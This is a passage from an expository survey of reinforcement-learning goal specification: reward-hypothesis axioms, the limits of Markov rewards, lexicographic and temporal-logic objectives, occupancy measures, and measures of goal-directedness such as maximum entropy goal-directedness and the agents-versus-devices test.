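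Reinforcement learning is built on a version of this assumption. Richard Sutton's reward hypothesis is that everything we mean by goals and purposes can be thought of as maximising the expected sum of a number received at each step. In *Settling the Reward Hypothesis*, Bowling, Martin and colleagues (2022) set out to find exactly what must be true of a goal for the hypothesis to hold. They describe a goal as a preference relation over lotteries whose outcomes are finite histories of observations and actions. They also extend their result to a designer who, like the evaluator here, sees something different from what the policy sees, such as the full state of the environment.

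If the four axioms hold, we can easily define the reward for each step as the amount by which it raises $u(h)$, the value of the history $h$. These rewards always add up to the total change in the history's value. But calculating one may require remembering the whole history, whereas a state value depends only on the current state. Bowling and colleagues wanted a Markov reward, which depends only on the latest step, and they needed a fifth axiom to get it.

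They call it temporal γ-indifference. Let $t$ be a single step, let $X$ and $Y$ be any two lotteries over histories, and let $t \cdot X$ be the lottery $X$ with the step $t$ put in front of every history. Each step has a number $\gamma(t)$ between 0 and 1. The axiom is that, for every $t$, $X$ and $Y$,

$$\frac{1}{1+\gamma(t)}(t\cdot X)+\frac{\gamma(t)}{1+\gamma(t)}\,Y \;\sim\; \frac{1}{1+\gamma(t)}(t\cdot Y)+\frac{\gamma(t)}{1+\gamma(t)}\,X$$

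where $\sim$ means that the evaluator is indifferent between the two sides.

This is easiest to follow when $\gamma(t)$ is 1, so that all the probabilities are one half. Let $t$ be a step in C, $X$ a step in A and $Y$ a step in D. One coin gives "C then A" on heads and "D" on tails. The other gives "C then D" on heads and "A" on tails. Both coins include the step in C with probability one half, and they differ only in whether A or D follows it. The axiom requires indifference between them, and with the state values above, each has an expected total of 2.

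If the first four axioms hold as well, we can replace the lotteries with their values and rearrange:

$$u(t\cdot X)-u(t\cdot Y)=\gamma(t)\,\big[u(X)-u(Y)\big]$$

A step can therefore shrink the gap between two possible futures, or leave it alone, but it can't reverse the gap. Now let $Y$ be the empty history, with a value of zero, and write $r(t)$ for the value of the step $t$ alone. The equation becomes

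$$u(t\cdot X)=r(t)+\gamma(t)\,u(X)$$

Applying this repeatedly gives a sum of rewards, each multiplied by the $\gamma$ of every earlier step. Bowling and colleagues prove that such a Markov reward exists if and only if the preferences satisfy all five axioms. When $\gamma$ is always 1, the sum is the plain total from the start of this section. A smaller $\gamma$ discounts future rewards. *Optimizing Return Distributions with Distributional Dynamic Programming* (2025) adapts the axiom to the common case of a single discount factor for every step.

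Shakerinava and Ravanbakhsh reached similar results from slightly different axioms. Their memorylessness axiom requires only that past events never change which of two futures is better. It gives each step a reward and a positive multiplier, which may be greater than 1, so a step can increase as well as decrease the difference in value between two futures. To get a plain sum of rewards, they need a stronger axiom, additivity, under which the past also never changes how much better one future is than another. Bowling and colleagues show that, given the other four axioms, additivity is equivalent to temporal γ-indifference with $\gamma = 1$.

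The theorem also fixes the zero point, which the evaluator was previously free to choose. Adding 3 to every state value raises all the totals equally if every trajectory has the same number of steps, but favours longer trajectories if lengths vary. For example, two steps in B total 4 and three steps in C total 3, but after the addition they total 10 and 12. Bowling and colleagues compare histories of different lengths, so their rewards can be rescaled but not shifted.

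### A goal that breaks the fifth axiom

Suppose a robot puts out two shoes, one at a time, and the evaluator wants a matching pair. Let $X$ be the step of putting out a right shoe and $Y$ the step of putting out a left shoe. If the first shoe is a left one, $X$ is the better second step, so by the equation above $u(X)$ must be greater than $u(Y)$. If the first shoe is a right one, $Y$ is better, so $u(Y)$ must be greater than $u(X)$. No choice of $\gamma$ satisfies both requirements.

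Bowling and colleagues discuss a goal with the same structure, in which a policy must choose different actions in two states. They took it from *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward* (2021), which proved that no Markov reward can express certain goals. *On The Expressivity of Objective-Specification Formalisms in Reinforcement Learning* (2023) raises the question of whether such cases show that the axioms are too strict or that the goals are unreasonable.

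It is reasonable to want a pair of shoes. The problem is that the reward depends on the latest action, and the description of that action leaves out the shoe already on the floor. If the state includes both shoes, the evaluator can give a high value to states that contain a pair. State values are therefore more flexible than the example suggests, provided the state includes whatever part of the past the evaluator cares about.

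### From histories to policies

The theorem ranks lotteries over finite histories, but policies can run forever. Bowling and colleagues make two assumptions to connect them. The first is that, in a given environment, one policy is at least as good as another exactly when, after some step, the evaluator always considers its history so far at least as good. If chance is involved, the evaluator compares lotteries over the policies' possible histories. The second assumption is that a reward captures the goal exactly when ranking policies by their expected total reward gives the same ranking. Here, one policy ranks at least as high as another exactly when its expected total eventually stays at least as high.

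With A worth 3 and no discounting, the first assumption overturns the result of the four-step example. After $n$ steps, where $n$ is at least 4, Late has $3n-6$ points, Steady $2n$, Gambler an average of $1.5n$, and Early 9. From step 7 onwards, the order is Late, Steady, Gambler, Early. The state values are the same as in the four-step example, but the evaluator now keeps counting points after step 4.

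Abel and Ho describe this as one natural way to compare policies, but not the only one. The lead can switch between policies for a long time, as long as it eventually settles. If it never settles, neither policy is at least as good as the other, even though the evaluator can compare their histories at every step. For example, suppose one policy repeats the cycle A, D, D, A and another repeats D, A, A, D. The first is ahead after one step, the second after three, the first again after five, and so on forever.

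The first assumption also makes two policies equally good if they produce the same histories. A policy gets no credit for what it would have done in a state it never reaches.

### Objections to completeness and independence

*Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning* (Abel, Ho and Harutyunyan, 2024) recommends treating the five axioms as restrictions that a designer accepts by writing down a reward. Completeness, for example, excludes the view that happiness and justice can't be compared. *Illuminating the Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning under Evolutionary Light* (Hamidi and Deacon, 2025) gives a biological version of this objection. Hamidi and Deacon accept the theorem on its own terms, but argue that evolution produces organisms in different niches, such as grass and grasshoppers, and that there is no fact about which is better.

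An evaluator who shares these doubts can still compute a single score for each policy. Since any two numbers can be compared, the score implies some rate of exchange between happiness and justice, even if no one believes in that rate. It may be more honest to report separate scores for happiness and justice and leave some pairs of policies unranked.

The objection to independence concerns goals with a budget. Hamidi and Deacon give the example of an animal that gathers food while keeping its risk of death within some limit. Suppose the limit is 10%, a short trip brings in 1 unit of food with no risk, and a long trip brings in 5 units with a 20% risk. The short trip is better because the long one breaks the limit. Now suppose the animal tosses a coin before either trip and stays at home if it lands tails, with no food and no risk. The long trip now has a 10% risk and brings in 2.5 units on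 average, against 0.5 for the short trip, so it becomes the better choice even though both trips were mixed with the same alternative. Bowling and colleagues show that goals of this kind, called constrained goals, can violate both independence and continuity.

The unseen coin is a fairly strong reply to this. Once the coin has landed heads, the animal that planned a long trip faces a 20% risk, which its own rule forbids. The budget makes more sense for someone who is responsible for many animals or many days and cares about the overall death rate rather than any single trip.

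### When one goal comes strictly first

Continuity fails if the evaluator will not give up any amount of one goal for any gain in another, however large. Suppose D is a fatal accident and no improvement from B to A could justify even a tiny chance of it. Continuity requires some gamble between A and D to be exactly as good as B. For this evaluator there is no such gamble, because one that is certain to give A is better than B, and one with any chance of D is worse.

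Giving D a very low value doesn't solve the problem. Suppose D is worth −1,000, and a careful gambler has a 1 in 2,000 chance of staying in D forever and otherwise stays in A forever. Over four steps its expected total is about 9.99, which beats Steady's 8. However low the value of D, a gambler with a small enough chance of ending up there will still beat Steady.

*Beyond Scalar Rewards* (Shakerinava, Ravanbakhsh and Oberman, 2025) therefore replaces the single number with a list. It builds on a 1954 theorem by Hausner. If preferences satisfy completeness, transitivity and independence but not necessarily continuity, expected values can still represent them, as long as each outcome may have several numbers in order of priority. The ordering is lexicographic, like that of words in a dictionary: the lottery with the higher first expected value is preferred, the second value matters only if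 the first is tied, and so on.

Two numbers per outcome are enough if there is one kind of unsafe outcome and the evaluator's preferences among safe outcomes are continuous. A safe outcome gets 0 as its first number and its ordinary value as its second. An unsafe outcome gets −1 and 0. The expected first number is then minus the probability of an unsafe outcome. In the version for sequences of steps, an unsafe event ends the trajectory and cancels any value the policy had accumulated. If D is unsafe, the four policies score as follows over four steps.

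| Policy | First number | Second number |
|---|---|---|
| Steady | 0 | 8 |
| Late | 0 | 6 |
| Gambler | −0.5 | 6 |
| Early | −1 | 0 |

Early had the highest plain total but comes last here, because it is certain to end up in D. Steady and Late are equally safe, so they are ranked by their ordinary totals. The careful gambler ranks below both because its first number is −0.0005.

In a finite environment with ordinary discounted rewards, there is always a policy that is optimal from every starting state and needs no memory or randomness. Shakerinava and colleagues prove that this remains true when continuity is given up and rewards are lexicographic, if the multipliers that act as discount factors are below 1. It can fail for constrained goals, where the best policy may have to randomise and may depend on the starting state. Shakerinava and colleagues attribute this difference to independence,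 which lexicographic goals satisfy but constrained goals can violate.

The evaluator can no longer trade one number off against the other. Reducing the chance of disaster from two in a billion to one in a billion outweighs any gain in the second number. Shakerinava and colleagues acknowledge that goals which can't be traded off may be uncommon in practice, and that lexicographic objectives are still hard to optimise. The second number only breaks ties, and in most realistic environments hardly any two policies carry exactly the same risk, so it would rarely matter. An evaluator who estimates risks from trial runs also can't distinguish a tie from a very small difference.

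The authors also concede that a single number may be enough when the environment is known and fixed. For the four policies in the table, a plain total with a one-off penalty of 10 for entering D gives Steady 8, Late 6, Gambler 1 and Early −1, the same order. But with that penalty the careful gambler would score about 11.99 and rank first. The penalty would have to exceed 7,988 for Steady to rank above it, and an even more careful gambler would require a larger one.

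## Scoring whole trajectories

Some goals concern the path the world takes, not just the states along it. Someone may want a robot to visit two rooms, never enter a certain state, or keep a promise it made earlier. Whether the robot has kept its promise can depend on what happened long ago, but adding up state values scores each moment separately.

Suppose a robot watchman must check the vault and then the yard. It starts in the hall, and each trip takes it into one of the two places and back. Checking a place doesn't change it, so the state of the environment is the robot's position.

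| Patrol | Trajectory | Goal met? |
|---|---|---|
| Vault first | hall, vault, hall, yard, hall | yes |
| Yard first | hall, yard, hall, vault, hall | no |
| Vault twice | hall, vault, hall, vault, hall | no |

The first two trajectories contain the same states equally often, so adding up state values gives them the same score. Discounting later steps can break the tie, but no state values will then rank "vault first" above both "yard first" and "vault twice". The first comparison requires the vault to be worth more than the yard, while the second requires it to be worth less.

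An evaluator can avoid this by giving each whole trajectory a number, here 1 for the first patrol and 0 for the others, and averaging over chance. This allows far more goals, including, as critics point out, goals that any policy would satisfy perfectly.

### Sets of acceptable policies

*On the Expressivity of Markov Reward* studies the same difficulty for policies. David Abel and his co-authors imagine a designer, Alice, who has to convey a task to a learner, Bob, through a reward. Alice might describe her task by ranking policies, or by ranking trajectories of some fixed length. The simplest description divides the policies into acceptable and unacceptable ones. The policies are deterministic and choose each action from the current state alone. A reward expresses Alice's division if every acceptable policy has a higher expected discounted total reward, from the starting state, than every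 unacceptable one.

For each kind of task, the paper gives cases that no Markov reward can express. The smallest has the same structure as the pair of shoes, with two states, two actions and the task of using a different action in each state. For example, suppose a lamp is red or green and has two buttons, X and Y. The lamp starts red, and pressing either button changes its colour. XY denotes the policy that presses X when the lamp is red and Y when it is green. The acceptable policies are XY and YX, and the unacceptable ones are XX and YY.

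The lamp alternates, so XY collects the reward for X at red, then the reward for Y at green, and so on. With a discount factor $\gamma$ below 1, its total is

$$V(XY) = \frac{r(\text{red}, X) + \gamma\, r(\text{green}, Y)}{1-\gamma^2}$$

The other three totals have the same form. Adding the totals of the two acceptable policies uses each of the four rewards exactly once, and so does adding the totals of the two unacceptable ones. Therefore

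$$V(XY) + V(YX) = V(XX) + V(YY)$$

If both acceptable policies scored higher than both unacceptable ones, the left side would be larger than the right, which is a contradiction. The task remains inexpressible whatever the discount factor is and however the actions change the state.

Suppose that only YY is unacceptable to Alice. If she only requires the other three policies to score higher than YY, a reward of 1 for X and 0 for Y is enough, and XX scores highest. If she also requires those three to tie for best, the equation rules this out, because when three of the totals are equal, the fourth must be equal too.

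A step in one of the paper's proofs gives a more general reason for the failure. One can get from any policy to a best one by changing the action in one state at a time, without ever lowering the total. If every acceptable policy beats every unacceptable one, changes that start from an acceptable policy never reach an unacceptable one. So a chain of single changes through acceptable policies must connect any two acceptable policies. XY and YX differ in both states, and the only policies between them, XX and YY, are unacceptable. In the paper's other example, a robot on a grid must always move in the same direction, but any direction will do. The four acceptable policies differ from one another in every cell, so changing the action in one cell of any of them makes it unacceptable.

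The paper also gives an efficient algorithm that finds a suitable reward or reports that none exists. In tests on small random environments, mostly with four states and three actions, nearly every setting included some sets of acceptable policies that no reward could express. The share of expressible sets fell as the acceptable policies became less alike. Because the experimenters drew these sets at random, and few random sets correspond to a task anyone would want, the exact shares are weak evidence about ordinary goals. The paper also proves that a task may have a suitable reward in each of two environments but no single reward that works in both, which matters to anyone who tests policies in several environments.

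### Occupancy measures

A Markov reward fails to capture these goals because its total depends only on how often a policy is expected to be in each situation, and when. An occupancy measure records this information by adding up, for each state, the discounted probability of being there at each step. With a discount factor of 1/2, the first step counts as 1, the second as 1/2, the third as 1/4 and so on, for a total of 2. The four policies from the running example divide their 2 units among the states as follows.

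| Policy | A | B | C | D | Discounted total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Steady | 0 | 2 | 0 | 0 | 4 |
| Late | 0.25 | 0 | 1.75 | 0 | 2.5 |
| Early | 1.75 | 0 | 0 | 0.25 | 5.25 |
| Gambler | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 3 |

The last column is the sum of each entry times the value of its state (3, 2, 1 and 0). Two policies with the same row get the same total whatever the state values are. For instance, Gambler has the same row as the variant that tosses the coin again at every step.

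Researchers usually count transitions instead of states, with a separate entry for each combination of state, action and next state. This distinguishes the two coin-tossers. Gambler has 1 unit on staying in A and 1 on staying in D, while the repeated tosser has 0.5 on each of the four possible moves.

Even this finer measure doesn't record which moves belong to the same trajectory. Suppose the watchman's goal is to check both the vault and the yard, in either order. One policy tosses a coin at the start and then goes to the same place on every trip, while another tosses a coin before each trip. With a discount factor of 1/2, the measure under both policies is 2/3 for each of the two moves out of the hall and 1/3 for each of the two moves back. Every Markov reward therefore gives the two policies the same total, although the first never meets the goal and the second is almost certain to meet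 it eventually.

The two policies differ in their trajectory lotteries, which give the probability of each whole path. The first policy's lottery has only two paths, while the second's spreads its probability over every sequence of trips.

### "Eventually", "always" and "next"

Linear temporal logic is a language for stating goals about trajectories. Each formula is either true or false of a given trajectory. "Next P" means that P holds at the following step, "eventually P" that it holds now or at some later step, and "always P" that it holds now and at every later step. These operators can be nested and combined with "and", "or", "not" and "if". A policy's score is the probability that its trajectory makes the formula true.

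| Formula | Steady | Late | Early | Gambler |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| next C | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| eventually A | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0.5 |
| always not D | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0.5 |
| eventually (A and next D) | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 |

A fourth operator, "until", expresses the order of events. The watchman's original goal is "not in the yard until in the vault, and eventually in the yard". A promise to repay loans becomes "always, if the robot borrows, then eventually it repays". "Eventually" sets no deadline, so repaying after a century would count. An evaluator can set a deadline with a chain of "next"s.

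Joining two formulas with "and" gives a goal that requires both, which differs from blending the behaviours that suit each one. Abel and Ho illustrate this with a rat that on one occasion wants a large cheese and a small blue one, and on another wants the large cheese and a small pink one. Each goal requires a detour to a different side. Averaging the two routes might send the rat straight to the large cheese without reaching either small one.

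The drawback of this clarity is that a trajectory either satisfies a formula or doesn't. Steady, Late and Early involve no chance, so each scores 0 or 1 on any formula, and at least two of them must tie. An evaluator who ranks Steady above Late and Late above Early can't express that ranking in a single formula.

### Seventeen ways to specify an objective

Rohan Subramani and his co-authors compare 17 kinds of specification in *On The Expressivity of Objective-Specification Formalisms in Reinforcement Learning*. One kind can express another if, in every environment, it can produce every ranking of policies that the other can. They determine whether the first kind can express the second for all 289 ordered pairs. The table groups the 17 kinds by what they take as input.

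| Input | Specifications |
|---|---|
| Single steps | Markov rewards, either discounted or as a long-run average; reward machines; regularised reinforcement learning |
| One trajectory at a time | temporal logic; any function from trajectories to numbers; a function of one discounted total, or of several |
| Totals already averaged over chance | a function of one average, or of several; a ranking of lists of averages |
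| Occupancy measure | a function; a ranking |
| Trajectory lottery | a function; a ranking |
| The policy itself | a function; a ranking |

A reward machine adds a small memory to a Markov reward. It has a finite number of internal states, changes state as events occur, and bases the reward on these changes. For the watchman, it could start in "nothing checked", switch to "vault checked" after a visit to the vault, and give a reward of 1 when a visit to the yard follows. Regularised reinforcement learning adjusts the reward according to the policy's action probabilities, for instance to favour unpredictable behaviour.

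A function that assigns a number to every trajectory can express anything that discounted rewards, long-run averages, temporal logic or reward machines can. But none of discounted rewards, long-run averages and temporal logic can express everything that either of the other two can.

Suppose the world starts in B and the policy moves it to A with probability $p$ at each step. It then stays in A. The formula "eventually A" has probability 1 for every $p$ above zero and probability 0 when $p$ is zero. The long-run average jumps in the same way, but a discounted total always varies continuously with $p$. If A is worth 1, B is worth 0 and the discount factor is 0.9, the total is 9 when $p$ is 1 and about 0.09 when $p$ is 0.001, and it approaches zero as $p$ does. No discounted Markov reward can therefore rank all positive values of $p$ equally and above $p = 0$. Reward machines have the same limitation.

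The other specifications also have gaps. Temporal logic can't strictly rank three policies when no chance is involved. A long-run average ignores anything that happens only at the beginning, so it gives Late the same score as a policy that stays in A from the first step.

Trajectory scores can't express every ranking of policies either. Suppose an evaluator wants at least a 50% chance of a certain trajectory and doesn't care about any further increase. An average of trajectory scores is linear in that probability, so if it ranks 50% above 0%, it must also rank 100% above 50%. A function applied after the averaging can level off at 50%, but functions of a single average can't express every ranking that trajectory scores can. Reward machines, temporal logic, long-run averages, regularised reinforcement learning and functions of a single average can each express some ranking that none of the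 other four can.

Functions of trajectory lotteries cover all the specifications discussed so far. Rankings of lotteries cover slightly more, because they include some lexicographic orderings that no single number can represent. Functions of policies can't express those orderings, but they can separate two policies that behave differently only in states neither ever reaches, which no ranking of lotteries can do. A direct ranking of policies can express any ordering of policies, because it lists the ordering itself.

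It isn't clear how much an evaluator gains by going beyond trajectory scores. Subramani and colleagues point out that if only finitely many trajectories are possible, any ranking of trajectory lotteries that trajectory scores can't express violates continuity or independence, two of the von Neumann–Morgenstern axioms. Someone who accepts both axioms and judges policies only by their trajectory lotteries doesn't need more than trajectory scores.

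One of the paper's equivalences also depends on unlimited numerical precision. A function of a single discounted total is as expressive as a function of the entire trajectory. With our usual state values and a discount factor of 1/10, Steady's total is 2.222…, Late's is 1.11333… and Early's is 3.33. The digits list the state values in order, so a suitable function can read the trajectory from them and assign it any score. A computer that stores 16 digits would lose everything after the sixteenth step, and the authors concede that the result may not carry over to practice.

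The comparison has a more serious restriction for path-dependent goals: it covers only stationary policies, which choose their actions, possibly at random, from the current state alone. For these policies, the occupancy measure determines the trajectory lottery, so the two are equally expressive as inputs. The watchman that tosses one coin and then repeats its choice isn't stationary, because it has to remember the result. Once such policies are included, occupancy measures can no longer express everything that reward machines can. The paper acknowledges this and notes that all its negative results still hold.

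Stationary policies are also poor at meeting path-dependent goals. A stationary watchman in the hall chooses the vault with the same probability $p$ on every trip, so in two trips it checks the vault and then the yard with probability $p(1-p)$, which is at most 1/4. A watchman that remembers whether it has been to the vault can succeed every time.

### Putting the history into the state

Defenders of state values can reply as they did about the pair of shoes, by putting the relevant part of the past into the state. They can add a record to the watchman's environment with four possible entries: nothing checked, only the vault checked, vault then yard, and yard first. A state is then a position together with an entry, and only nine combinations can occur. If states with the entry "vault then yard" are worth 1 and the others 0, the patrol that checks the vault first totals 2 and the other two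 patrols total 0.

In principle this always works, because the record can hold the entire history. Any score for a finished trajectory is then a score for its final state. The theorem in *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward* still holds, but it takes the description of the states as given, so an evaluator who is free to choose the description can get around it.

Treating the whole history as the state greatly increases the number of states. After 20 trips, the watchman could have any of 1,048,576 histories, and each further trip doubles the number. This makes little difference to an evaluator who only wants to score a finished patrol, since that takes one pass through the record, but it makes a good policy harder to find. A learner that estimates the value of each state separately needs to visit states repeatedly, but if the state is the whole history, it never returns to the same state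 within a run. It can't apply what it learned after one history to another unless it has some way to generalise. Abel and his co-authors give this as one reason for concentrating on Markov rewards.

Most histories differ in ways that don't matter, however. In *History-Dependent Recursive Preferences in Markov Decision Processes*, Haskell (2026) works out how much of the past a decision-maker has to remember. He considers someone who chooses how much to consume over a fixed number of periods, and whose tastes and attitude to risk may depend on the past. For example, someone used to consuming a lot might get less satisfaction from a given amount. Modellers often choose in advance what to remember, such as wealth or a measure of habit, but Haskell derives it from the person's preferences.

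The method merges two histories if they end in the same physical state, the person is indifferent between them whenever the same plan follows both, and they remain equivalent after any shared next step. Haskell proves that this gives the smallest memory that still allows preferences to be evaluated one step at a time. Under some further conditions on the available choices, an optimal policy for the smaller problem is also optimal for the original one.

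The same rule sorts the watchman's 1,048,576 histories of 20 trips into three groups. In 524,288 the robot started with the yard, in 524,287 it started with the vault and later checked the yard, and in one it went to the vault every time. The fourth entry in the record, "nothing checked", applies only before the first trip.

The smallest sufficient memory can still be large. If the goal is to visit each of 20 rooms in any order, the record must show which rooms the robot has visited, and there are again 1,048,576 possible sets of rooms. Haskell's result also assumes that the person's preferences are consistent over time, so that they will later agree with the plans they make now. The result doesn't cover people whose tastes change in ways they would now reject.

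In Abel and Ho's view, a reward has no meaning apart from preferences. They treat the reward as a goal's form and the ranking of policies it produces as the goal's meaning, just as linguists separate a sentence's grammar from its meaning. A trajectory score and a value on a state enlarged to include history can therefore differ in form but mean the same thing, much as "eat out less" and "cook at home more" can describe nearly the same goal. The choice still matters in practice because some forms are easier to compute with. Markov rewards suit dynamic programming, which finds the best actions by working backwards from state to state. Abel and Ho leave open whether a theory of goals should start from the form or the meaning.

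Changing the form of a score can easily change what it rewards. A runner training for a marathon might earn a point for every minute by which today's time improves on yesterday's. If slower days lose no points, the runner can collect points forever by alternating slow and fast days. If the runner also loses a point for every minute by which the time worsens, the gains and losses cancel out, and the undiscounted total depends only on the first and latest times.

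## Inferring the goal from the behaviour

The approaches so far measure how well a policy serves a goal that the evaluator has chosen. Another approach starts from the behaviour and treats a policy as optimising for a goal to the extent that assuming the goal helps to predict what the policy does. The evaluator does not have to fix a performance measure beforehand, but still has to choose which goals to consider.

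### The intentional stance

The idea goes back to the philosopher Daniel Dennett, who described several strategies for predicting what a thing will do. An observer who takes the physical stance uses the laws of physics and the thing's physical make-up. An observer who takes the intentional stance treats the thing as a rational agent and predicts that it will do what it ought to do given its supposed beliefs and desires. Dennett held that an observer is justified in ascribing a goal to something when doing so helps predict its behaviour. Yudkowsky applies the same idea when he points out that Stockfish's victory is easier to predict than its next move.

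Orseau, McGill and Legg (2018), in *Agents and Devices*, discuss three of Dennett's examples. Someone could say that a falling stone wants to reach the ground, but they would have to explain why its path is a parabola. Newton's laws predict the path directly. A thermostat is a borderline case, because the rule "if it is too cold, start heating" and the goal "keep the room near the set temperature" are about equally simple. For a program that plays Go, the intentional stance works much better. A mechanical description of AlphaGo's move-proposing network would be mostly a long list of arbitrary-looking numbers, while "it wants to win" is short and informative. This holds even if the network only reacts to the current position and never searches ahead.

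To turn the stance into a measure, an evaluator needs a model of how an agent that pursues the goal imperfectly would behave, and a rival prediction to compare it with. The measures below differ mainly in these two choices.

### Maximum entropy goal-directedness

MacDermott, Fox and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring Goal-Directedness*, use the example of a mouse in the middle of a corridor. A piece of cheese lies to the left or the right with equal probability, and the mouse sees where it is and moves one way or the other. Their measure, maximum entropy goal-directedness, takes four steps:

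1. Choose which decisions to explain and a candidate goal, written as a utility function $U$. Here $U$ is +1 if the mouse gets the cheese and −1 if it doesn't.
2. Work out what pursuing that goal would look like at every level of skill. For each expected utility that some policy could attain, take the policy that attains it and is otherwise as random as possible.
3. Among these model policies, find the one that best predicts the observed decisions, judged by the average logarithm of the probability it gave them.
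4. Subtract the average logarithm that a uniformly random guess would have earned.

The second step includes all levels of skill because a clumsy mouse can still be after the cheese. It asks for as much randomness as possible so that the model assumes nothing about the mouse beyond the goal and the skill. When the policy can see the state of the environment, the model policies form a family with a single parameter $\beta$, and the measure becomes

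$$\text{MEG}_U(\pi)=\max_{\beta}\ \mathbb{E}_\pi\left[\sum_t\left(\log \pi_\beta(a_t\mid s_t)-\log\frac{1}{|A|}\right)\right]$$

where $|A|$ is the number of available actions. For a single decision, $\pi_\beta$ chooses each action with probability proportional to $\exp(\beta\,\mathbb{E}[U\mid a,s])$. It is completely random when $\beta$ is 0, and as $\beta$ grows it comes closer to always choosing the best action.

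Suppose the mouse moves towards the cheese 80% of the time. The best-fitting model has $\beta=\log 2\approx0.69$ and also moves towards the cheese 80% of the time. Its average log-probability is $0.8\log0.8+0.2\log0.2\approx-0.50$. A random guess earns $\log\frac12\approx-0.69$, so the mouse scores 0.19. A mouse that always goes to the cheese scores 0.69, the maximum for one choice between two actions. (These are natural logarithms, and 0.69 is one bit.)

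A mouse that always turns left scores 0 for this goal because, although it is perfectly predictable, assuming that it wants cheese doesn't help to predict what it does. A mouse that runs away from the cheese 80% of the time scores 0.19, because a negative $\beta$ fits its behaviour equally well. MacDermott and colleagues note that one could give negative scores to policies that do worse than random, but they leave this out for simplicity.

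Multiplying the utilities by a nonzero number or adding a constant to them doesn't change the score, because neither operation changes the family of model policies. An older technique for recovering goals from behaviour lacks this property if a utility function is plugged in directly. Under that technique, the average log-probability for the mouse that always goes to the cheese is −0.13 with the original utilities and −0.018 with doubled ones, although doubling doesn't change the goal. The new measure also gives 0 to any policy that can't affect the goal. Its maximum grows with the number of decisions, so a policy that makes ten choices among four actions can score up to 13.9.

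When there are many steps, an algorithm starts with some value of $\beta$ and adjusts it repeatedly. For each value, it works backwards from the last step to calculate how good each action is for a model policy with that $\beta$, then computes the model's expected utility. It raises $\beta$ if the observed policy achieves more expected utility than the model, and lowers it if the observed policy achieves less. Predictive accuracy has a single peak in $\beta$, so the algorithm can't get stuck at a value that is only locally best.

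Suppose that, at each of four steps, a policy chooses which of the states A to D comes next. The table gives the scores of Steady, Late, Early and Gambler from the earlier sections for three candidate goals, using the measure with the optional minus sign.

| Policy | A, B, C, D worth 3, 2, 1, 0 | Be in A | Be in B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Steady | 0.41 | −1.15 | 5.55 |
| Late | 0 | 0 | −1.15 |
| Early | 0.95 | 2.20 | −1.15 |
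| Gambler | 0 | 0.58 | −1.15 |

Steady's total of 8 under the usual values was close to Early's 9, but those values hardly help to predict that Steady will choose B every time. The goal of being in B predicts this perfectly. Late and Gambler score 0 in the first column because their expected total is 6, the same as for random choices. None of these scores can be worked out from the trajectories alone, because they also depend on what else the policies could have done. If Steady had no way of leaving B, all its scores would be 0.

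### When the goal is unknown

An evaluator with no particular goal to test can define a class of utility functions and take the highest score that any of them achieves. MacDermott and colleagues use a small neural network that assigns a utility to each state, and adjust the network and $\beta$ together. The search may miss the best utility function, so its result is only a lower bound on that highest score.

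They tested both versions in CliffWorld, a 4 by 10 grid of squares. A policy earns 10 points in the goal square and loses 10 on a cliff square and 1 anywhere else, and the wind pushes it one square towards the cliff with probability 0.3. Some policies were optimal for the reward, and others were ε-greedy, which means they acted at random with probability ε and took the best action otherwise. None of the policies were trained networks.

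As ε rose from 0.1 to 0.5, the score for the environment's own reward fell from 2.4 to 0.20, and the score for the best utility function found fell from 26.1 to 2.9. Both were close to 0 by ε = 0.7. The gap between 2.4 and 26.1 is surprising for a policy that pursues the reward nine times out of ten. It probably arises because the model policies make serious mistakes less often than minor ones, while an ε-greedy policy is as likely to step off a cliff as to take a harmless detour. If so, the low score reflects the assumed pattern of mistakes more than a failure to pursue the reward.

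The second experiment made the goal easier by widening it from one square to four. As the goal widened, the optimal policies' scores for the true reward went from 37.8 to 21.4, 16.8 and 18.9. MacDermott and colleagues explain the fall by saying that, when more policies do well, doing well is weaker evidence of deliberate optimisation. The slight rise at the end doesn't fit this trend. The score for an unknown utility function stayed between 32 and 36, because the policies always headed for the nearest goal squares and so appeared to be strongly optimising for those squares in particular. An evaluator who assumed the best-fitting goal was the true one would have concluded that the policy had a narrower goal than the one it was optimal for.

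The choice of variables matters even more. If the candidate goals may refer to the policy's own actions, every deterministic policy gets the maximum score, because any behaviour then fits some goal. MacDermott and colleagues therefore conclude that scoring a language model for goals about the text it outputs wouldn't be very informative. If the evaluator leaves out the variable the policy pursues, the score may be misleadingly low. Two nearly identical policies can also get very different scores if a single different action at the start leads them to different parts of the environment.

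### Agents and devices

MacDermott's baseline is a random guess, which is easy to beat. A policy may be highly predictable for reasons that have nothing to do with goals, and a fairer test would set the goal against the best mechanical explanation. Orseau and colleagues do this with Bayes' rule. They describe a "device" by a direct mapping from inputs to outputs and an "agent" by the function it optimises. They give each kind of explanation a prior probability of one half, so that

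$$P(\text{agent}\mid\text{behaviour})=\frac{M_g}{M_g+M_d}$$

where $M_g$ is the average probability that the agent hypotheses gave to the observed actions, and $M_d$ is the same for the device hypotheses.

In the test, a triangle moves around a grid with walls and four coloured balloons. If the triangle is a device, it reacts only to its last move and whatever is in front of it, which allows about $10^{14}$ deterministic rules. If it is an agent, it tries to reach one of the balloons and sometimes takes a wrong step. The numbers below are negative log-probabilities, so lower is better, and each unit of difference multiplies the odds by about 2.7.

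| Behaviour | Device | Agent | Better explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Runs in circles for 25 steps | 18.0 | 37.5 | device |
| Goes straight to a balloon | 18.2 | 11.3 | agent |
| Takes 66 steps to a balloon 36 steps away | 83.5 | 72.0 | agent |
| Moves at random for 100 steps | 141.6 | 144.1 | device |
| Changes its target midway | 64.5 | 92.1 | device |
| The same, if agents may switch goals | 64.5 | 30.3 | agent |

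The slow route to the balloon still counts as an agent's because the balloon is hard to reach by simple reactions. The random moves get a 0.92 probability of coming from a device, although neither explanation fits them well, because the method compares only agents and devices. The last two rows describe the same path, and whether it looks like an agent's depends on whether the evaluator thought to include agents that change their minds.

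The probability that Steady is an agent depends heavily on the list of hypotheses. Suppose the agents are ε-greedy pursuers of a single state, with all four states and all error rates equally likely, and the devices pick each state with some fixed probability, with all sets of probabilities equally likely. Steady's first four choices of B then raise the probability that it is an agent from 50% to 65%, and 20 choices of B raise it to 95%. The probability keeps rising because the device class covers many more patterns and so puts less probability on this one, not because the later choices are more purposeful. If the devices were instead "always choose A", "always choose B" and so on, with occasional errors, they would predict exactly what the agents predict, and the probability would stay at 50%.

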